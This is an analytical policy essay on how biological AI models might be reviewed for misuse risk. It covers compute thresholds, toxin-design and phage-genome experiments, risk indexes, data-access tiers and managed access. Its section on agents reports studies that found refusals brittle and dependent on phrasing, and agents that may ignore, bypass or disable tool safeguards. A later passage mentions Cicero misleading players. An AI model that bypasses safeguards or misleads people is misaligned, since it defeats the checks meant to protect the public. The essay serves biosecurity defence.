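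Scale still helps with some tasks in biology. ESM3's score for predicting structure on one set of proteins rose from 0.777 to 0.848 to 0.879 as the model grew. Fine-tuning also helped the largest version far more than the smallest, whose success on the design tasks rose only from 15 to 19 per cent. *ProGen2* found some signs that larger models do better on proteins far from anything in nature, and *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* makes a similar case for ProGen3, which has 46 billion parameters. These two findings are a reason not to dismiss compute altogether, because designing proteins unlike natural ones is closer to what biosecurity experts worry about than ranking small mutations is.

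### The case for compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler argued that compute is the most suitable measure available for a first filter on general-purpose models. It tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. They proposed that models above the threshold undergo evaluations and a risk assessment, and that the results, rather than compute, determine which safeguards each model needs.

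On this view, it is a mistake to criticize a compute threshold for missing AlphaFold 2, which it was not designed to catch. The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds were meant to pick out a few very large general models from thousands of others, and they do that easily. Even Halstead, who doubts that compute thresholds will work for biological tools, agrees that compute strongly predicts the capabilities of language models.

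This is a good defence of the general thresholds, but not of a threshold for biological models. The US order's 10²³ threshold applied the same test to systems for which the link between compute and capability is much weaker. False alarms are acceptable in a first filter because closer review will clear them, but the models it misses get no further review.

### What a lower biological threshold would catch

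When Halstead counted in 2024, three models appeared to exceed 10²³ FLOP: ESM3, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, and Galactica, a scientific language model from Meta. Epoch AI thought that the order probably didn't cover Galactica, because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences and most of Galactica's training data was text. Epoch AI pointed out that developers could train a language model on every known protein sequence, using 10²⁵ FLOP, and its data would still not be primarily biological. The largest ESMC and the larger Evo 2 have since passed 10²³ FLOP. The order would have covered Evo 2, but President Trump revoked it a month before the Evo 2 preprint appeared.

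Lowering the threshold to 10²² FLOP would have added more than a dozen models by early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count, including the largest ESM-2 model. It would also cover the middle-sized ESM3, at 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, but not AlphaFold 2 or the open ESM3 model.

A threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would cover both, but it would also cover training runs that an ordinary university group can afford. Epoch AI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, so a run a thousand times smaller would cost several thousand dollars. Many of the models above the threshold would be harmless, and a small model trained or fine-tuned on data from dangerous viruses could easily remain below it.

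Enforcement would also be harder. Epoch AI could find compute estimates for only a small part of its database because biological models have so many designs. A graduate student who trains a structure predictor on a shared university cluster may never have calculated how much compute the training used, whereas a frontier company has engineers who track this closely.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold may also grow slowly. Epoch AI's first survey found that the training compute of biological models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years, but Villalobos and Atanasov later found that most of the growth came before 2021. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would probably cover few models for some time, which would make it easy to apply but limit what it could find.

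The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that other people often build on large models. A developer who assessed a widely used base model before release could warn the laboratories that fine-tune it, and a reporting duty at 10²² or 10²³ operations would reach some of those developers while they could still change the training data. That would justify requiring a short report to a regulator, but not treating models below the threshold as safe.

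## Experiments and expert assessments of the added risk

Training compute, open weights and a missing risk assessment are all indirect signs of danger. The danger itself depends on what researchers call marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what somebody could already do with textbooks, search engines and older software. Marginal risk is hard to measure because a biological or chemical attack takes several steps, and a narrow model usually helps with only one or two.

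Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding a workable design, a 5 per cent chance of making it and a 20 per cent chance of then using it successfully. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. A model that raised the first figure to 50 per cent would make a successful attack five times as likely, but the attacker would still fail 199 times in 200. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is alarming. Most experiments so far have measured only the design step.

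### A drug-discovery model and 40,000 predicted toxins

Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022. The small American company's software proposes possible medicines and avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company to speak about misuse. For the talk, the researchers made the software look for toxic molecules instead. It ran on the company's own server and proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in under six hours.

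Some of the molecules on the list were known chemical weapons that the training data had not included, which suggests that the list was not random. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known agents.

The researchers did not make any of the new molecules or measure their toxicity. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) still wrote that scientists had explored the design of more toxic molecules only computationally.

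Without such tests, the figure of 40,000 is hard to interpret. A program that searched 4 million harmless molecules and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would also produce a list of 40,000. The error rate for the new molecules is unknown. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as chemists working for the same six hours with ordinary software. An attacker could already look up known chemical weapons, and a long list of new candidates would not help with the harder job of making one.

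The demonstration is better evidence about oversight. Urbina and colleagues were specialists who worked with toxicity data every day, yet they wrote that this kind of misuse had never occurred to them before the invitation. Their model was also far too small and specialised for a frontier policy or a compute threshold to cover it.

### Working viruses that infect bacteria

In 2025, King and colleagues went a step further by building their models' designs. They used fine-tuned versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete bacteriophage genomes, then tested whether the resulting viruses could infect and kill *E. coli*. Aharony (2026) reports in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that 16 of the 285 synthesised designs worked. Several differed enough from known phages that they could plausibly count as new species.

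That is a success rate of 5.6 per cent, which is impressive for whole genomes and was enough for researchers who could test every candidate. But the other 269 designs failed, and only laboratory work showed which ones they were.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, an article on reviewing such research before it begins, notes the concern that similar methods might work for small viruses with pandemic potential. The phage study provides limited evidence on whether they would. The phages had small genomes, and scientists have studied their relatives for decades. Evo's developers had also trained the models on many phage genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, so the models had much more relevant data for designing phages than they would have for designing human viruses.

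A phage also needs only to infect one kind of bacterium in a dish, while a virus that caused a human epidemic would have to enter human cells, withstand the immune system and pass from person to person. Researchers can quickly see whether a phage kills harmless bacteria, but they have no safe or quick test for spread between people. A success rate of one in 18 would therefore be much less useful to somebody designing a human virus.

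The study does remove one source of reassurance, which was that AI could not write a working genome for a virus of any kind.

### What expert committees think the models can do

A committee of the US National Academies had relied partly on that reassurance in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published earlier in 2025. It concluded that biological models could already design molecules such as toxins and had only a limited ability to modify existing pathogens. They could not design entirely new viruses, partly because nobody had the data to train them for it. The committee also stressed that designing something on a computer does not remove the difficulty of producing it.

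The phage result qualifies the third conclusion but does not overturn it. King and colleagues started from a well-understood family of viruses and fine-tuned their models on it, which is a smaller achievement than designing a virus from scratch. Still, the result shows that statements about what AI cannot do in biology can quickly need caveats.

Pannu and colleagues listed what a dangerous model would be able to do. They started with the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research, which named nine kinds of worrying experimental result, such as making a pathogen more harmful or harder to detect, and four more for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. For each of the thirteen, they described the AI capabilities that could help someone achieve it. They judged that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of these capabilities, the design of viral variants that evade existing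 immunity.

The list is organised by capability because lists of named pathogens go out of date. Biologists increasingly combine parts from different organisms, so a model could help create something dangerous that is not on any list. Pannu and colleagues would test for capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic before testing for those involving toxins, because toxins do not spread from person to person.

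To test a protein model, an evaluator has to give it a computational task and may then need a laboratory to check the answer, whereas companies can test chatbots by asking them questions. Because such experiments can be hazardous, Pannu and colleagues discuss "peaceful proxy" tests, in which a harmless protein or organism replaces a harmful one. The phages, for example, were safe to build but leave open the question about human viruses.

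In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. Their list is therefore mostly one of capabilities to test for. They add that it would also be valuable to learn that most models have none of them.

### How the Global Risk Index rates individual tools

The Global Risk Index, the source of RAND Europe's shortlist of 57 tools, goes furthest in assessing individual models. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in September 2025. Their assessors sorted biological tools into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting pathogens' properties.

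RAND considered which steps towards harm each of the 57 tools could help with. It scored each tool's maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse, and combined these into a composite score. It rated 13 tools Red, the highest level of concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Zakaria reports that more than 60 per cent of the Red tools are open source. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, puts the fully open share at 61.5 per cent, which corresponds to 8 of the 13. Availability is part of the score, so an open tool should rate higher than an equally capable closed one, and some of the eight might not have been Red if their developers had kept them private. The high share therefore does not necessarily mean that developers are especially free with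 their most dangerous tools.

It still makes sense to consider how available tools and data are. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), open tools and data are more concerning than those of drug companies, which already restrict access to much of what they produce.

The ratings depend heavily on the assessors' judgement about which capabilities are relevant to misuse, how mature a tool is and how much weight to give each part of the score. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, such as computational tests. A Red rating is therefore a reason to test a tool and does not mean that anyone has shown it to be dangerous. It also does not measure the probability of an attack or how much the tool adds to what people could do without it.

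Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings either because, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the public version does not name the 57 tools. Withholding the names is understandable, since a public ranking could help the wrong people choose a tool. But it also means that developers cannot publicly challenge ratings they disagree with, and other experts cannot see whether they would reach the same ratings.

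Two names, EVEscape and ESM3, have since become public. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) chose both for an experiment in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* because the index had identified them as priorities for immediate attention. EVEscape predicts which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies. These predictions are useful to vaccine designers and might also be useful to someone trying to make a vaccine fail.

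The index's assessors rated ESM3 a priority despite EvolutionaryScale's expert consultation and safeguards. This suggests that a company's review does not settle whether a model is risky. The assessors may have been judging the larger versions, or may have had a lower bar for concern than the company's reviewers. Without a shared test, an outsider cannot tell which group judged the risk more accurately.

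The findings of the committee and the index can both be right, because a tool could be among the most worrying in the world and still be unable to design a new pandemic virus. The committee asked what biological models can do at all, while the index's assessors asked which tools most deserve attention.

### The sceptical case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and found it thin. It concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". The group that wrote it included researchers at AI companies, universities and a research institute.

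The models were less reliable than their reputation suggested. Several studies had found that AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful than experimental ones for working out how a drug might bind. Critics said this was partly because the model did not account for factors such as temperature, acidity and other molecules. If drug companies with large budgets struggled to turn predictions into products, a malicious user probably would too.

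Good data were also scarce, partly because companies keep much of their data private. Peppin and colleagues therefore expected biological models to improve more slowly and less predictably than language models.

The last and most important part concerns the laboratory. Using a biological model well takes skill, and turning its output into a living organism takes equipment, materials and practical knowledge that people mostly learn by doing. Peppin and colleagues cite an assessment that creating a new pathogen requires a well-resourced team, expertise in several technologies and extensive testing. The Soviet biological weapons programme had all of these, yet its scientists recalled that producing a new strain was complicated. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case of anyone using a biological model to cause real-world harm.

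Some of this evidence is out of date. The complaint that AlphaFold ignores other molecules applied to AlphaFold 2, but AlphaFold 3 can model proteins together with DNA, ions and potential drugs. The phage experiment and the study in which language models helped novices with computer-based biology tasks also came later. Peppin and colleagues relied on earlier chatbot studies, with 45 and 100 participants, which found no statistically significant benefit for people planning attacks or answering related questions. Studies of that size can miss a moderate effect, and the chatbots they tested are now several generations old.

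A supporter of review could also object that a lack of evidence offers little reassurance when hardly anyone has looked for it. And if only states and highly skilled groups can use biological models, that reduces the number of possible attackers but does little to limit the damage one of them could do.

The argument about laboratories has held up better. Most of the phage designs failed, even though experts made them in a good laboratory with a harmless target. Research on screening shows a similar pattern. Wittmann and colleagues showed that redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern could get past the software that DNA suppliers used, but did not establish that the proteins would work. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory research with safe substitutes that suggests proteins that both evade screening and keep their function are still hard to produce with current tools.

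Peppin and colleagues call it "irresponsible" to dismiss safety work on AI and biology, though they are sometimes read as doing so. They want researchers to study the whole chain of steps and compare results with what people can do using existing tools. These sceptics also recommend focusing more on models built specifically for biology, which frontier policies leave out, rather than on all general-purpose models.

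### The call for better measurements

In August 2026, Aharony and an unnamed colleague made a similar request, though they were more worried. They noted that several organisations now catalogue biological models, but that these catalogues list each model's size, openness and reported safeguards, not what it enables. They had found much less published work that measured the models themselves.

According to the post, one experiment might show that there is no real gap, a few researchers might fill it in a year, or the subject might need a whole field. The post also includes a request for criticism, which makes it more useful as a list of open questions than as evidence that the danger is large.

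One question is how well a model performs on viruses if its developers trained it only on other forms of life. All organisms share ancestry to some degree, so a model might learn something about one group from another. The developers' tests of ESM3 and Evo 2, which were trained on data filtered to remove viruses, do not show how much of the lost ability the models could recover with fine-tuning or more data from distant relatives. If they could recover most of it, leaving viruses out of the training data would give little protection.

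Researchers could also use harmless proteins to study how much a protein can change before it stops working. If designers can get a protein past screening only by altering it so much that it no longer works, the screening is stronger than it appears from the results of Wittmann and colleagues.

Aharony also gives reasons why the research might not matter. General-purpose AI may learn to work directly with biological sequences and make specialised models obsolete. Laboratory skill may remain the real obstacle. Some results might be too dangerous to publish, which would make the research less useful for public policy. The point about laboratory skill is the sceptics' main argument, and measuring the models would not answer it. Answering it would take a study that followed people from a computer design to a finished, harmless product, with and without a biological model. Such a study would be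 slow and expensive, but it would come much closer to measuring marginal risk than anything published so far.

### Can language-model agents run biological tools?

Sceptics doubt the added risk partly because biological models take skill to operate. The user has to find the right tool, prepare the data, choose settings and deal with errors, often by typing commands instead of using a website. A language-model agent might do all of this for them. According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2024 that one of its models completed a task using AlphaFold in 10 per cent of attempts, and that the other models tested never did. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a later benchmark, has agents use protein-design tools in a longer dual-use workflow.

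Lee and colleagues at RAND published a broader test in June 2026, covering seven language models released between February and April that year. Four were closed and three had open weights.

The first part tested how well the agents chose tools. The agents, which could search the web, answered 32 questions about what particular tools do and 29 that described a goal carrying some risk. Each question came in two forms, one with a list of 53 tools to choose from and one with no options. With the list, six of the seven models scored above 80 per cent on the questions about what tools do. Scores on the questions that described a goal were mostly between 30 and 70 per cent.

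Some of that drop came from refusals, which counted as wrong answers. But models that refused almost nothing also did worse, either because connecting a tool with a goal is harder or because the second set of questions was harder for other reasons. The researchers wrote the two sets separately, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

The second part tested whether agents could operate a tool. Agents had ten attempts at each version of a task. With EVEscape, they had to find the right programs in its code, reproduce some missing scores and add them up correctly. Many of the models that agreed to try succeeded most of the time. With the open version of ESM3, they had to redesign a protein to differ from the original by more than 10 per cent. One of the two targets was green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that biologists use as a glowing marker. The researchers checked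 whether the agent had used ESM3's main functions and whether the result had a sensible length and starting point.

The agents usually understood what to do but were not fully reliable. One closed model repeatedly produced proteins of the wrong length because it overlooked gaps in the data file. Another submitted proteins without the required first amino acid, even though the error was visible to it. A third often gave up because the computer had no graphics processor, even though it had been told in its instructions that it did not need one.

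Small errors like these matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time will complete all ten correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Even a non-expert who catches an occasional error could therefore improve the results considerably. Lee and colleagues did not allow such help, so they think their test may underestimate the risk.

Other features of the test made it easier than real use. The researchers had already installed the tools and their supporting software, which can be frustrating to do. They also didn't check whether any of the redesigned proteins would work. Unless the prompt listed the amino acids that the fluorescent protein needs, agents often preserved only some of them, so many of the designs might not have glowed. The test also had no human comparison group, so the results show what agents can do but not how much they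 would help a person.

The strongest closed general-purpose models often refused tasks involving viruses, or a filter stopped them. The open-weight models seldom refused, and they did about as well as the closed ones on the fluorescent protein. A novice who needs help with a biological model may therefore not have to get past a company's safeguards. Lee and colleagues also consider the refusals brittle, because they depended so much on how the purpose was described in the question.

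### Why reviewing each part alone can miss the danger

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief published in July, describes two ways agents and biological tools together might increase risk. Agents could make existing tools easier to use, without any advance in biology. They could also make more severe harm possible by helping experts combine several tools and design things they could not design before. The brief draws on the views of experts at AI companies and elsewhere. It cites the RAND test as evidence on the first point but offers less direct evidence on the second, mostly describing what agents "could" do.

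Reviewers who assess either part alone may judge it safe for a reason that no longer holds when someone combines the two. The table gives a simplified example with a hypothetical protein model and chatbot.

| Question | Protein model alone | Chatbot alone | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it produce advanced protein designs? | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Can someone without training use it? | Rarely | Yes | Possibly |
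| Likely conclusion of a review | Low concern, because few people can use it | Low concern, because it designs poorly | Depends on a test of the combination |

The first reviewer correctly finds that the protein model is hard to use, and the second that the chatbot is poor at design. But each conclusion depends on a weakness that the other system can make up for.

AI agents may weaken safeguards that depend partly on the user lacking time or skill. A developer may add a check to a biological tool that would stop most human users, but the Frontier Model Forum cites RAND experiments which suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable such checks. It also warns that agents might help users restore abilities that developers removed by filtering the training data, or rebuild a restricted tool from its published description. Developers of narrow systems have used or might use all three of these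 safeguards.

Testing combinations of tools and models is hard because there are so many. Pairing the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index with the seven models in the RAND test would make 399 pairs, and real projects often use several tools in sequence. Lee and colleagues tested fourteen of those pairs. Further testing could reasonably start with the Red tools and the most capable agents.

A company about to release a new agent can test it with existing biological tools, but the developer of a biological tool can test it only with the agents available at the time. ESM3's developers released it in June 2024, when language models could barely operate such tools. Within two years, several could. The open version of ESM3 had not changed, but an assessment that relied on the tool being difficult to use would have been out of date.

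The Frontier Model Forum accepts that AI companies should test their agents with biological tools and monitor what the agents do with them. It also says the companies are not in a position to monitor the wider collection of tools. A company could find through testing that a particular university model becomes dangerous when an agent uses it, but could respond only by restricting its own agent.

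## Proposed triggers based on capability, data and access

A university group can check a model for dangers before posting its weights, if something triggers a review. Compute and generality are poor triggers for specialised models, so biosecurity researchers have proposed triggers based on what the model can do, what data it was trained on, and who will be able to use it. Most of these proposals are voluntary schemes or ideas for new laws. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), no mandatory US federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model as of July 2026.

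### Checking for dangerous functions

The simplest capability trigger is a short list of dangerous functions that every developer checks its model against before release. A model with any of these functions gets a closer assessment, and the rest are published as usual. Developers do the check themselves and don't have to count training operations or decide whether their model is general. Experts at a 2025 workshop in Paris strongly supported "if-then" rules of this kind, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.

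Pannu and colleagues' thirteen groups of worrying capabilities could serve as a list. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), offers another list, adapted from the Global Risk Index, with misuse scenarios for eight types of tool. The developer of a model that predicts pathogens' properties would ask whether someone could use it to find changes that make a pathogen more virulent, more resistant to drugs or able to infect new species. For tools that design small molecules, one scenario is the design of new toxins, so the list would have covered the drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 of them.

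A group that predicts enzyme stability could finish such a list in minutes. A yes leads to a full assessment, which Carter and Butchello think needs people who know how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and who might attempt one. They accept that many developers have neither the experts nor the money for this. For those developers they suggest three warning signs: the model uses new experimental data, it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or it works across a wide range of organisms.

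RAND plans to automate part of this work with its Risk Index Observatory, which it is building on the approach of the Global Risk Index. The observatory will eventually search the web for new biological tools, and a specialised language model will read their technical descriptions and help pick out the ones experts should assess. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. This should keep the ratings up to date, but the observatory can find a tool only after somebody has described it publicly, and its weights may already be online by then.

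A planned self-assessment tool, the RIO calculator, could help earlier. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, and the calculator will estimate the risk and point them to voluntary safeguards. A small laboratory could use it to compare open weights with a filtered website before choosing. RAND says the calculator will not function as "a safety certificate", which is wise because the result will depend on the developer's own description. A group that doesn't realise its protein model also works on viruses would probably get too low a score. Developers can also ignore a high score.

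In 2026 RAND also published *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, a method for assessing the risk that someone uses AI to modify certain capabilities of viruses. An advantage of scoring the change to the virus rather than the software is that a small model would get the same attention as a large one that enables the same change. But the method would not help the developer of a toxin-design tool, because it is built around viruses.

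Some questions on a list can't be answered without a test, and few standard tests exist for narrow biological models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for standard tests of frontier models, so that scores are comparable across models. It also proposes legal protection for developers who submit their models to independent testing and deal with the risks it finds. That protection might not influence a university group, which probably has little fear of being sued over a free protein model, but standard tests would save the group from inventing its own.

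A capability list will miss dangers that nobody anticipated and abilities that a model gains later through fine-tuning or connection to an agent.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting earlier, with the data. Its Biosecurity Data Levels sort new data by how much they might help an AI model learn something dangerous.

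| Level | New data it covers | Control on access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics choose hosts, jump between species, survive outdoors or evade detection | Accreditation of the user's identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks |
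| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use | Secure research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known strains | Screening in advance | As for level 3, plus facial recognition |

The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. All four restricted levels in this preliminary version concern viruses, so data from an experiment on anthrax bacteria or a plant toxin would also be at level 0. Level 1 could include even newly sequenced viruses of cattle or tomatoes, but its controls are fairly familiar. GISAID, the virus database, already requires users to register with an institutional email address.

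At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, sending their code to a secure computer that holds the data. Staff would check the results before anything left. Researchers in England already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar users from taking out the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. The rule on data would therefore determine, before training, whether a model could have open weights.

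The case for these proposals depends on whether the training data make much difference to what a model can do. Both ESM3 and Evo 2 made poor predictions about the viruses their developers had left out of the training data. ESM3 is the better evidence because its developers compared it with a version trained on unfiltered data.

Some of Bloomfield and colleagues have also tried adding viral data back to Evo 2. They fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans, then tested it on human viruses that were not in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model predicted these sequences better than the original did, and it was also better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports the claim that such data matter. It also weakens the case for relying on leaving viruses out of the training data, because anyone can download Evo 2's weights and fine-tune them in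 the same way. The experiment partly answers Aharony's question about how much lost ability a model can recover, but it does not show that the model matched one trained on viruses from the start.

The main objection to a rule on data is that it cannot remove the many copies of published virus sequences. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) points out that people who don't follow a developer's safeguards can fine-tune the model on data still on the web.

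Bloomfield and colleagues limit their proposal to new data. They think this is enough because the most useful data are measurements of what viruses do, such as how strongly a mutated protein binds to human cells. These measurements take money and expertise to produce, and it is hard to predict how a virus will behave from its sequence alone. Jaspreet Pannu, who helped write the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have such data, but that nobody should post them where downloads are anonymous.

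The reply is reasonable but depends on an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues call preliminary. They acknowledge that several models of how well viruses function, including the one used to design bacteriophages, learned from sequences without such measurements. If future models can learn enough from sequences that are already public, restricting new experiments will achieve little. That would be true even if biological tools keep needing large datasets, as the National Academies committee expected.

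Under the proposal, the lead researcher would classify the data before collecting them, ideally with a simple official tool, and a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Unlike most US research oversight, the rules would apply to companies as well as to federal grant holders. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for data controls in *Science*. One coauthor, Michael Imperiale, had told the National Academies workshop that dangerous work reaches journals far too late, a problem that classifying data before the experiment would avoid.

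Most small laboratories would only have to confirm that their data were at level 0. At higher levels, secure environments with enough computing power for AI would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one, with user fees towards its running costs. Delay could be as much of a problem as money, since committees that control access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health can take months to process a request. Some proposed controls are also far from ready. One, which recognises users by how they type and move a cursor, needs months of records for each person.

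The proposal would lift the restrictions for a virus that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly during an outbreak saves lives. This is a strong reason, but an outbreak is also when laboratories produce the most data on how a dangerous virus behaves, and those data will stay public after it ends.

### Managed access

An access trigger depends on how a laboratory plans to release its model. Under the framework that Carter and Butchello propose, a laboratory may give everyone the full model only if the risk is very low, so planning an open release is itself a reason to assess the risk. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested a shared platform for managed access, and Carter and Butchello's later paper works out which users should get what access.

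| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
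| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

Access through an API lowers the requirements by one level because the developer can still filter requests and cut off users. At level 2, an automatic check of an email address and an institutional affiliation may be enough. At level 3, the developer might also hold a video call or look at a passport, and at level 4 it would check grant documents or contact one of the applicant's colleagues.

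Managed access, often described as a measure for a few very dangerous tools, would apply more widely under this framework. ESMC and Evo 2 resemble the example for level 2, and may belong at a higher level now that laboratories have tested designs made with related models. Under the framework, Biohub and the Arc Institute should not have made the weights public. Level 2 is the most contestable part of the proposal, because it would restrict some of the most widely used models in the field on fairly weak evidence of danger.

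The checks could also take a lot of time. If only 1,000 people accounted for Evo 2's roughly 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face, and each check took half an hour, checking them all would take 500 hours. Automatic checks would avoid most of this work, but smaller organisations told Carter and Butchello that hosting and legal fees were also a problem. A laboratory where students leave every few years may struggle to keep any system running. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to provide cheap hosting and pay for shared platforms.

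Managed access conflicts with the principle that other scientists should be able to reproduce published work. Most journals and many funders require authors to share data and tools openly, and several organisations told Carter and Butchello that they had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. Critics cannot inspect or retrain a model if they can only get its predictions through a website, which was part of the complaint about AlphaFold 3.

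Carter and Butchello reply that developers should accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, and that the code alone may be enough to judge a new method. They also argue that an API can widen access, since many biologists have neither the skills nor the computers to run a large model from its weights. Both points are fair, but some scientists would benefit more than others, because checks of legitimacy tend to favour established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

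Outsiders can retrain a small model from public code and data, so a developer who wants effective control over it would also have to restrict the data, which is possible only if the data are new.

### RAND's roadmap of August 2026

RAND's August 2026 plan combines controls on tools and data with protections at later stages of weapon development. Its nine measures fall into four classes, which Axios describes as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. The first class is the important one for specialised tools. Steph Guerra, the lead author, supports large projects to produce biological data but wants "tiered systems of access" for the datasets most relevant to misuse. Guerra said AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

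The roadmap considers only attacks roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). A laboratory that used this threshold to decide what to review would ignore a tool that could help someone poison a few hundred people.

RAND sorted possible attackers into six types, from poorly resourced individuals to states with research close to that of the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop an individual, but it will mostly fail against a state, which has to be deterred. This weakens the case for managed access to biological models, because the skilled, well-funded groups that can get the most out of these models are also the most able to rebuild them. The case is stronger if AI agents let less skilled people use the same tools, and RAND's experiments suggest this is starting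 to happen.

Several of the measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and ScholarPeer reports that the hardest would take more than four years to build. Other researchers have suggested interim steps for design tools already in use. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) favours filters on users' requests to design tools and on the tools' outputs. It also proposes that DNA suppliers screen a record of how the customer designed a sequence. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep such records, but notes that institutions have limited capacity to review them. None of these steps would prompt a developer to examine a model before release, though they might limit the damage if a model were released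 without being examined.

### A university model of virus mutations

Suppose a university group wants to help vaccine designers by predicting which mutations let coronaviruses escape antibodies. It could train a small model on public sequences alone, or add its own measurements of several thousand mutated proteins.

A capability list would flag both versions, since every such list includes evading immunity. The group would notice the problem with almost no effort. It would then need advice on what to do, and a self-assessment tool such as RAND's calculator could provide only some of that advice.

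The two versions would face very different restrictions under the data levels. The proposed rules do not cover the public sequences, so the group could train on them and publish the weights. The new measurements would probably be at level 4 if they identified variants that escape immunity better than known strains. The group would have to classify the data before starting the experiments, might have to train the model in a secure environment, and probably could not publish its weights. If the coronavirus were causing a major outbreak at the time, most of these restrictions would not apply.

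Under NTI's framework, the version with new measurements closely matches the example for level 4. People would need a specific project to get the weights, and vaccine researchers with a good reason could use the model through a website. The other version might be at level 3, but the restriction would provide little protection because outsiders could rebuild the model from the published method and public data.

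The version trained on public data is therefore harder to control. Only the capability list would reliably flag it, and data controls and managed access could do little to contain it. The group would mainly have to decide whether to build and describe the model at all. With the other version, the group could keep control of both the measurements and the weights, as long as it acted before posting a preprint. A funder could require the capability list with each application, and in the EU the Commission's power to designate models might eventually cover a few of the most capable ones.

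### Game agents and photographs

Pluribus, a poker program, would pass all of these checks. The biological lists include no dangerous functions related to poker, NTI's framework covers only tools trained on biological data, and Pluribus learned without any dataset. PIGEON, a model that works out where a photograph was taken, would also pass. Its Street View images would count as level 0 data, as would all other data that does not come from a virus.

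Capability lists would be the easiest of the three to extend. A list for photo-location models might ask whether the model can place an ordinary holiday picture to within a few streets, which the developer could test safely in an afternoon with their own photographs. A list for game agents might ask whether people play the game for money online and whether the agent has learned to mislead other players. The question about money would have flagged Pluribus, and the question about misleading players would have flagged Cicero.

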